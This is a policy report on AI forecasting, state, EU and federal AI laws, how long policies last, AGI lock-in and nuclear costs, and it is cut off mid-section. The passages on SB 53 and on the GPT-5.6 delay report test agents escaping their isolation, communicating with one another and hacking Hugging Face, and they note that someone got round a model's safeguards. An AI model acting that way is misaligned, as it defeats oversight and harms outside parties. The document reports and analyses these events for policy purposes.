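| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending workers' reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

The similar dates are weaker support than they appear, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's figures. If Anthropic's recent progress is unusual, several of the methods will be wrong in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors, though probably not large enough to change the main conclusion.

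Their earlier work gives some reason for doubt. The group's *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, described AI taking over coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the same transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group's forecasts also change a lot. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's expected date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

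Other forecasters were much more sceptical in August 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which the median expert saw a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the methods, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) put the chance at 8 per cent. Progress at a leading company has since doubled within about a year, so these estimates now look too low.

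Fully automated research in 2027 is likely enough that governments should prepare for it, but the bottlenecks could still delay it by years. Cunningham and colleagues' 9 per cent estimate doesn't contradict METR, because it is an average over the period since early 2025, and most of the acceleration came later in that period.

### Moving people into safety research

Safety research is a small field, so a few people can make a large difference. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 researchers move from a group of 2,000 working on AI capabilities to a group of 100 working on safety. The move shrinks the capabilities group by 2.5 per cent and expands the safety group by half. A developer that can double its staff in a year will soon replace the 50, so most of the benefit comes from their safety work.

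Senior researchers may be especially valuable because they attract others, as the émigré chemists seem to have done. A foundation or government would not need anyone else's consent to pay for their moves. But the full benefit in chemistry took about 20 years to appear, and safety research may have only a few years before AI does most of the work. Unless automation stalls, recruiting experienced researchers who can switch now is therefore worth more than funding new doctoral places.

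AI may also speed up safety research, but perhaps less than capabilities research, because safety results are harder to check. A developer can measure whether a new method cuts the cost of training, but has no equally simple test of whether a model would behave well in untested situations. People who can do safety research are therefore likely to stay scarce for longer than capabilities researchers.

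### Whether researchers keep their influence

Companies currently depend on their researchers, who can refuse a project, resign or report a danger. Researchers' collective statements therefore carry some weight. Partial automation may give more leverage to those who remain hard to replace. If one engineer directs AI systems that do the work of eight people, the company loses much more when that engineer leaves.

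That advantage would disappear once AI could also direct the research. Barnett warns that restrictions aimed at human researchers would then be far less effective. Today, a government would struggle to recruit enough top researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing. With automated researchers, it would need only a few trusted staff, a capable model and enough chips.

Staff who want safety commitments from their employers therefore have good reason to seek them before research is fully automated, and to ask for terms that outsiders can enforce. A promise that depends on staff threatening to resign will lose its force when the company no longer needs them. Monitoring chips would still be useful then, because automated researchers need computing power even more than human ones do.

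## Passing and delaying AI laws in California, Washington and Brussels

A law can hold a company to its safety commitments even after the company no longer needs the staff who asked for them. Passing one is usually slow, because many people have to agree and each can demand changes. California took two bills and about 20 months to regulate frontier developers. The European Union took more than three years to pass its law, then less than nine months to postpone much of it. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed a model because the White House asked it to.

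| Measure | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | 39 months |
| EU postponement | Proposal, November 2025 | Old deadline, August 2026 | Under 9 months |
| California's SB 1047 | Introduction, February 2024 | Veto, September 2024 | Under 8 months |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | Signature, September 2025 | Under 9 months |
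| Federal ban on state AI laws | House vote, May 2025 | Senate removal, July 2025 | Under 6 weeks |
| Order against two Anthropic models | Letter, 12 June 2026 | Models offline, same day | Hours |
| Request to OpenAI | Limited release, 26 June 2026 | General release, 9 July 2026 | 13 days |

### California's first attempt

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill's thresholds were a cost of $100 million and 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut the model down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits (California Senate Rules Committee, 2025). The bill would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee developers. The state attorney general could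 have held developers liable for harm (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

The legislature passed the bill in August despite strong opposition from the technology industry, including OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on more evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz replied on the blog thezvi that the bill would mostly have required developers to have, disclose and follow a safety policy.

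Despite Newsom's complaint about size, the law he signed a year later keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and applies its main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. So industry opposition and the wish for more evidence explain the veto better. Newsom also had an economic reason for caution, since by his count California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

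### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. Wiener used it to shape SB 53, a second bill he had introduced that January. The Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to 0 in May. The Assembly then added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the Senate accepted the changes by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the first bill.

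| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Outside audits | Required | Large developers must say how far they used outside evaluators |
| Dangerous models | Release barred | No power to block a release |
| Shutdown mechanism | Required | Dropped |
| Oversight | New state board | Existing state offices |
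| Penalties | Liability for harm | Up to $1 million for each breach of the law |

The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must explain in a plan how they assess and reduce such risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A company may write a weak plan and comply with it, but if it later weakens the plan, it must publish and justify the change within 30 days.

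The opponents on the committee's list were mainly business groups, such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. Supporters included trade unions, the University of California and AI safety organisations. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers dropped safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. Late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final version covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not protect an engineer in another role who notices a danger.

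In July 2026, 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were among about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate and reached the open internet (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). The attack exposed another gap in SB 53, which did not cover it. Wiener called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer, but it requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

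Newsom responded to one alarming incident within about two months. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that his September order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, which two years of argument had not achieved. But the order is easier to undo than a statute, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

### What compliance costs, and the case against regulation

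SB 53 is cheap for the state. California's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly on eight staff. Planning a public computing cluster, which the law also requires, would cost another $2.5 million.

Nobody has a reliable figure for what developers spend on compliance. A post from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, suggests that AI laws could cost billions of dollars across the economy, but calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". If complying with SB 53 took 20 people at $500,000 a year each (invented figures), it would cost $10 million a year. That would be 2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties, and 0.02 per cent for a company with a hundred times the revenue. It would also be 2 per cent of the computing cost of one frontier training run.

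These figures partly support critics' claim that regulation favours large firms, since a fixed cost is a bigger burden on a company that has just crossed the threshold than on a larger one. But most start-ups never train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and those that do face much lighter duties until their revenue reaches $500 million. Supporters also told the legislature that the law required little beyond what large developers were already doing voluntarily. The critics' objection would be stronger against a licensing system, in which a small developer might run out of money while waiting months for approval.

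Critics also say that legislators are writing rules before they understand the technology. This was a reasonable worry about SB 1047, which would have required officials to decide which risks were unreasonable. It applies less to SB 53 because that law's main purpose is to collect information. Legislators acknowledged in the law that smaller companies may need regulating later, and they required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, but the department can only recommend changes. A supporters' letter describes a version in which the attorney general could have updated the definition of a large developer directly. The legislature must now pass another bill to change that definition, which makes it harder to weaken but slower to correct.

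### How the EU made its AI Act and then postponed it

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when most people had never used a language model. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament pushed for duties on general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral, but negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were scheduled to start in stages.

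| Subject | Original start | Start after postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that unclear rules were holding Europe back against foreign rivals. The technical standards on how to comply were also late. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws that included the new dates. To delay the high-risk duties, the package had to take effect before the original deadline of 2 August 2026.

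The postponement needed the consent of the same institutions as the Act, but took less than a quarter of the time. Negotiators had a much narrower question to settle, and the approaching deadline put pressure on holdouts. Companies that complied early are worse off after a delay, because they have paid for work that their rivals can now put off. If companies expect another postponement, they will have less reason to prepare for the new dates.

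The postponement weakened the rules on frontier AI less than it seems, because the duties on general-purpose models stayed in place. One postponed duty requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Perez finds that even this provision does not specify who may stop a system, when they may do so, or who is responsible if nobody does.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), SB 53 makes developers publish reports about their models, whereas comparable duties in the AI Act require disclosure to regulators. A regulator can see more of what a company considers confidential, but journalists and researchers can still use public reports if the regulator loses interest.

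### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban, and some Republican senators feared that it would cancel laws protecting children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates opposition to the ban, because Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Later that year Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill.

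President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some broadband funding. The department later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to win cases one at a time.

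By October 2026, New York and Illinois had joined California in passing frontier AI laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. These laws weakened the case for federal inaction and strengthened the industry's argument for one national rule. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and a summary of the bill said it would prevent a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

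Congress still moved slowly. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but the full House had not voted on any of them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill after that summer's incidents (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

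### Three federal bills in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a large change from the year before.

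| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests models | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government staff inside companies | Binding standards, liability, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

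The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Obernolte, who led the first version of the FRONTIER Act, had not formally joined the revised one. The SAFE AI Act would do the most to regulate automated AI research, because it would let the government require meaningful human oversight and limit the inputs a company uses to develop new models. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect allow a ban on fully automated research.

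Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as some forecasters expect, the emergency power would matter far more than the rest of the bill.

### What the midterms and campaign money changed

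Democrats won back control of Congress in the November 2026 elections. From January 2027 they will run the committees, choose which bills reach a vote and be able to demand documents from AI companies. A federal law that only weakens state rules is now much less likely. But President Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as opposed to regulation, although he signed a voluntary accord with AI companies later that month.

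Any of the three proposals that doesn't pass within weeks will expire when this Congress ends, and its sponsors will have to start again in January. The text will already be written and the House will be friendlier, but the sponsors will still need some Republican votes in the Senate to end debate.

Public opinion favours AI laws. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. But people who want guardrails in general would disagree about any particular law, and those who support a law may not base their vote on it. Senator Bernie Sanders said AI had become a major campaign issue across the country. Some of voters' concern was about data centres, which they were rejecting in local ballots, rather than frontier models.

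AI companies and investors funded both sides. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that prefers a national framework to separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These are early commitments, not totals for the election, but they suggest that opponents of state regulation started with at least five times as much money.

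The spending has not yet led to a federal override of state laws. Leading the Future supported candidates from both parties, so the Democratic victory doesn't show whether its money worked. The industry seems to have had more success lobbying over details, as with the late changes to SB 53, than in open votes on a question the public understood. Hashim and colleagues expect AI spending on the 2028 elections to be far higher than on the midterms.

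### The request that delayed GPT-5.6

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6, its most capable family of models at the time, to only about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The US government had asked for the limit because it was worried about the models' hacking abilities, and it approved the customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the wider launch. The company opened the models to everyone on 9 July (Xinhua, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family*, 2026).

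No law required OpenAI to wait. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary system for examining frontier models up to 30 days before their release to trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing or approval, and the system wasn't due until August. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) describes the order as a reduced version of a draft that Trump rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because his former adviser David Sacks had concerns.

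Perez attributes the delay to voluntary agreements. OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to give a federal testing institute early access to its models, though this gave the government no power to stop a release. OpenAI had also recently seen what could happen to a developer that refused, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone within hours.

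The government's legal case against Anthropic was also uncertain. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence and takes effect without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more sceptical. Users receive a model's answers but not its parameters, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. At least one company sued over the order on 23 June.

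Anthropic complied with the government's order before disputing it. The government said that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, while Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and already known. The company trained a filter to block the method and restored the models worldwide on 1 July. The order led to a specific safety improvement in 19 days, but it also cut off Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom might have helped with the repair.

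Moving quickly made the process less fair and predictable. The government published no criteria and offered no appeal. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the result an informal licensing system with no consistent rules. Such a system lets officials favour companies they like, and the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default. Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to cooperate, according to S&P Global.

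The controls also didn't cover the most serious event of that summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. A review before public release would not necessarily have prevented the attack. Release rules don't apply to what a developer does with a model before releasing it, and internal use will matter more as companies automate their research.

Each delay lasted less than three weeks, but the practice has continued. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. This would make the power harder to withdraw, and also give developers published rules and a firmer basis for challenging decisions in court.

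### Which parts would be hard to undo

Agencies can outlast the policies that created them. The federal AI Safety Institute outlived Biden's AI order and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It kept its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and by May 2026 had added others with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Its staff and contacts were useful to a government that had rejected the original policy. But an agency still needs money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order relied on existing budgets and left it unclear who would pay for some of the new work.

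Reporting duties are moderately durable. Companies that have built a reporting process gain little from abolishing it, and three state legislatures would have to repeal their laws separately. A federal override could end all three at once. SB 53 also provides for a milder federal change, letting California accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal standard is at least equivalent. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California applies the law may also affect other governments.

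Whistleblower protection costs the state little, and information can't be taken back once an employee has disclosed it. Employees can also go to court themselves, so the protection depends less on officials' willingness to enforce it. Its main weakness in California is that it covers few people. Extending it to all staff and contractors would be an easy improvement, and companies would find it awkward to oppose in public.

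Liability would probably have the strongest effect on developers' decisions, because a court can award damages far larger than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the computing cost of one frontier training run. It would also be hard to leave unenforced without anyone noticing, since victims and their lawyers have their own reasons to sue. But companies have most to gain from removing it, and California's legislators gave it up to get a law passed. The SAFE AI Act's provision making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties will be among the hardest to pass, and its supporters' best chance may come soon after another incident.

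## How long laws last: evidence from close referendums

People who campaign for a liability rule, or any other law, usually have to guess how long it will stay in force and whether it would soon have passed without them. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, then at Stanford University, measured both using more than 800 US state policies decided in close referendums since 1900. In his abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), he describes the results as the first systematic evidence of how persistent policy choices are.

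### Comparing narrow wins with narrow defeats

Counting how many old laws survive would exaggerate the effect of passing them, because popular laws are both more likely to pass and more likely to get a second chance if they fail. Freitas-Groff therefore used only referendums that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, which is usually 50 per cent. A measure with 50.5 per cent support is hardly more popular than one with 49.5 per cent, and bad weather on polling day could have swapped their results. Since chance largely decided which of these measures passed, later differences between those that passed and those that failed should mostly come from the result of the vote.

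Oregon voters approved an income tax in 1930 by 105,189 to 95,207, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure Nos. 316-317, Progressive Income Tax Referendum (1930)*. The yes share was 52.49 per cent, just inside the 2.5-point limit, and the tax would have failed if about 5,000 yes voters had voted no.

Even within these limits, a measure with 52 per cent support is a little more popular than one with 48 per cent. A regression discontinuity design allows for this by fitting a line or curve to the results on each side of the threshold and measuring the jump where they meet:

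chance of being in force later = gradual effect of vote share + jump at the threshold

The jump is the estimated effect of passing. That estimate would be misleading if someone could manipulate close counts, or if places with narrow wins differed in other ways from places with narrow defeats. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, applied the same design to 1,640 local votes on preserving open land and found no sign of either problem.

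### The gap after a century

*How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (Freitas-Groff 2023) compares policies that narrowly passed in referendums with policies that narrowly failed. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 and 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, against just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed.

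At first every winning policy is law and no losing one is, so the gap between them is 100 points. Over the century it narrows by 60 points, about 20 from repeals and almost 40 from defeated policies that pass later. A campaigner who wins narrowly therefore has less reason to worry about repeal than about whether the policy would have passed anyway. Most of the defeated policies that later passed did so within the first few years or decades.

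Gill and colleagues studied the first five years in more detail. Towns that narrowly rejected a land-preservation measure later held, on average, 0.47 more referendums on the subject than towns that narrowly approved one, and passed 0.28 more. Much of the difference appeared within a year. About half of second attempts succeeded, but on average the towns that had rejected the first measure never caught up in funding.

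A gap of about 40 percentage points that lasts a century adds an average of 40 years in force (0.4 × 100), though some policies gain the whole century and others gain nothing. Freitas-Groff estimates that the total is probably 100 years or more, because the benefit continues after the first century. Changes became rarer as time passed, so the remaining gap should close slowly. If it halved every hundred years, the later centuries would add about 58 years, for a total of 98. But nobody has observed those later centuries, and by 2023 only votes held in 1923 or earlier were at least a century old.

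Either figure is far above the five years or so that charities typically assume when they estimate the value of a campaign. Some may choose a short period to allow for a law's effect fading. Freitas-Groff accepts that this could justify a figure of 50 to 100 years, but still considers five to ten years too low by a factor of ten.

The 40-point gap also understates the effect of a campaign that nobody else would have run. As *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) explains, outcomes after a narrow defeat can reflect a second referendum as well as the first. Adjusting for later attempts raises the estimated effect of a successful campaign to about 60 points. The adjustment assumes that winning has the same effect on the first attempt as on any later one, which Freitas-Groff concedes is a fairly strong assumption.

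### Why old laws stay in force

One explanation is that a law's beneficiaries act in ways that make them value it more, a theory Coate and Morris (1995) developed in *Policy Persistence*. For example, a farmer who gets subsidised water might plant thirstier crops and then have more to lose if the subsidy ends. Such a policy can survive even when a different policy would have left everyone better off.

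Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies built support in this way or that people changed their minds after a vote. The data fit declining attention better. A subject usually reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then falls back towards normal. Changing the law would take a new campaign, and few people care enough to start one. Small groups who decide what to propose therefore have a lot of influence over which laws exist decades later. The same inattention keeps bad laws in place, and many policies are out of line with social welfare as a result, according to Stanford IRISS's summary of the research, *Zach Freitas-Groff*.

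Freitas-Groff compared policies with large and small expected effects on state budgets and found no difference in persistence, which is evidence against the idea that old laws survive because they don't matter. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete raised the estimate of persistence, because states often repeal such laws.

### Where persistence was weaker

The results were similar across subjects and political leanings, but a few features did make a difference.

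| Feature of the policy | Effect on persistence |
|---|---|
| Heavy news coverage before the election cycle | Weaker |
| Many people directly affected | Weaker |
| Terms that are easy to bargain up or down, such as a tax rate | Some signs of weaker persistence |
| Support above 55 per cent | About 25 per cent weaker after a century, in a simulation |

The simulation comes from a later version of the paper. Popular policies persist less by this measure because those that fail at first are more likely to pass eventually. For a policy with more than 55 per cent support, the gap after a century would be about 30 points instead of 40.

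Income tax in Washington state shows how a defeated policy can come back in a milder form. Freitas-Groff contrasts Oregon, which has an income tax, with Washington, which went without one because of choices made almost a century ago. Washington's voters approved an income tax overwhelmingly in 1932, but the state's Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four, so the tax was not lost in a close referendum (Goodman 2012, *How Two State Tax Systems Have (and Haven’t) Shaped Metro Portland*). In March 2026 the legislature approved a 9.9 per cent tax on income over $1 million, according to ITEP, a tax policy think tank.

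Freitas-Groff also collected smaller samples from the US Congress and from referendums in other countries. These samples cover shorter periods but show a similar pattern, except that bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. This similarity makes it less likely that persistence is peculiar to American state referendums.

Executive orders may last longer than people commonly think. Freitas-Groff mentions a study that found even lower repeal rates for them, though it could not show whether another president would have issued the same order. President Biden's order on AI was an exception, as it was revoked after 15 months.

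### Whether AI laws would last as long

AI laws have most of the features that made other laws less likely to last. They get heavy news coverage and affect many people, and legislators can easily bargain over a compute threshold, a fine or a starting date. In an exit poll at the November 2026 elections, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). If most laws last because attention to them declines, AI laws will be less protected while the subject stays prominent.

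Defeated proposals are also more likely to return when the issue is prominent. California's governor signed a weaker AI safety law exactly a year after vetoing the first bill, so signing the first would have made the provisions they share law only a year earlier. For provisions that legislators dropped, such as compulsory outside audits, the gain might have been much longer.

New models and incidents keep reviving public interest in AI, which might otherwise fall after an election in which AI was a major issue, as interest in most subjects does. The parts of an AI law that attract little attention, such as the format of an incident report or a regulator's right to hire technical staff, are therefore likely to last longer than a famous threshold or a ban. Forty extra years per century is too optimistic as a general estimate for AI laws, but the usual five may be too low for these less noticed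 provisions.

### A law that survives but stops mattering

Freitas-Groff measured whether a policy, or some version of it, was still in force, not whether it still changed anyone's behaviour. A tax or voting rule that is still in force usually does change behaviour. But a law on AI can remain in force unchanged and stop affecting what developers do once they adopt methods that lawmakers did not foresee.

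The table shows how much this could matter if the gap stayed at 40 points for a century. It expresses the extra years in force as the equivalent number of years at the law's original strength.

| Time for the law's effect to halve | Extra years at full strength |
|---|---|
| Never halves | 40 |
| 20 years | 11 |
| 5 years | 2.9 |
| 2 years | 1.2 |

The lower figures are somewhat too small, because the gap is wider than 40 points in the first years after a vote. But if a law's effect halves every two years, even a law that nobody would otherwise have passed adds the equivalent of less than three years at full strength. In that case, how long the law stays on the books hardly matters, because almost all of the benefit comes before anyone is likely to repeal it.

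Regular updating can recover most of the loss. If an agency restored the law to full strength every two years, its effect would average 72 per cent of full strength, and the 40 extra years would equal about 29 years at full strength. A gain that large would often justify letting a regulator revise technical definitions, despite the risk that a later administration weakens them. Legislators can also write duties that age more slowly than a limit expressed in FLOP. A duty to report serious harm, for example, doesn't depend on how developers build their models.

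AI could also make a law unnecessary by removing the danger it addressed, or change government so much that today's laws no longer apply. Freitas-Groff expects such technological change to limit the effect of some policies more than politics does.

### Choices that advanced AI could make permanent

Advanced AI might make some political choices last far longer than any law has. The philosopher William MacAskill argues this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay replies to the view that the effects of present actions "wash out" over time unless those actions prevent human extinction. Under a framework MacAskill co-wrote in 2022, the effects must be contingent, predictably significant, and persistent for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.

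In the past, rulers died, their successors had different values, and new inventions or foreign rivals upset their plans. MacAskill thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could remove these causes of change. A dominant government that wanted to preserve a constitution could proceed as follows:

- Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
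- Build all military and police AI systems to obey the constitution, and have the AGI settle disputes about its meaning.
- Store copies of the AGI in several places in case some are destroyed.
- Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goals.

Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's systems were built to do. Longer lifespans could also keep the same leaders in power, and leaders might design new AI systems, or even their own descendants, to share their values.

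Control can start out temporary and become permanent. MacAskill describes a government that can secure itself for 10 years, uses those years to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and estimates that what happens this century will remove about a third of the expected variation in how good the long-run future could be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

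This argument depends heavily on the periods getting longer. Suppose a government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period. If the first period lasts 10 years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, five periods cover 310 years, and the government has a 59 per cent chance of surviving them all. If every period lasts 10 years, it must survive 31 of them to cover the same time, and its chance falls to 4 per cent. MacAskill gives reasons why power might become easier to keep, including better prediction, surveillance and the lack of outside rivals, but no government has yet shown that it can keep doubling the length of time it is secure.

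Almost every regime that tried to last forever has failed, which is the obvious objection to the idea that a future one could succeed. MacAskill replies that past upheaval doesn't prove future upheaval, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. The comparison shows that change can stop, but it doesn't show that political change will. Technological progress might continue for a very long time, and each advance could give a government's opponents a new opportunity.

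Enforcement by AGI also requires developers to give a system the right goals and confirm that it has them, which current methods can't do reliably. Even a faithful copy of the original would have to apply the constitution to situations its drafters never considered. It could detect that later versions had changed their goals, but it couldn't show the government whether an old rule still made sense. Officials might also disagree about which copy to trust.

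These objections make permanent control less likely, but even a small chance of it matters. Today's laws survive mainly because people stop paying attention, and a determined majority can still repeal them. An AGI built to enforce a constitution would prevent that. A law that kept military and police AI under the shared control of courts, legislatures and elected leaders would be unusually valuable because it would protect people's ability to correct every other law.

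## Nuclear power: how rules and opposition changed an industry's costs

A government can hold a technology back for decades without banning it. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. Nuclear power's share has stayed at about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. After 1978, no company started building a reactor that it later finished until 2013, when work began on two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. New reactors remained legal, but they had become too slow and expensive to build.

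### Learning curves

Most products get cheaper as companies make more of them, because workers gain practice and engineers remove mistakes. A learning curve describes this with a learning rate, the percentage by which the cost of a unit falls each time total output to date doubles:

cost = starting cost × (output to date ÷ starting output)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Forecasters usually assume that reactors have a learning rate of 1 to 10 per cent, meaning that their cost falls by that much each time capacity doubles. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues fitted a curve to 107 American reactors and found a rate of minus 115 per cent, so each doubling multiplied the cost by 2.15. The table applies both rates to an industry that starts with 10 gigawatts and a cost of 100.

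| Capacity built so far | Cost at a 10% learning rate | Cost at the measured US rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 100 | 100 |
| 20 GW | 90 | 215 |
| 40 GW | 81 | 462 |
| 80 GW | 73 | 994 |

Because an average like this could hide progress within each type of reactor, Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the four most common standard designs separately. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

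### The dispute over the cost data

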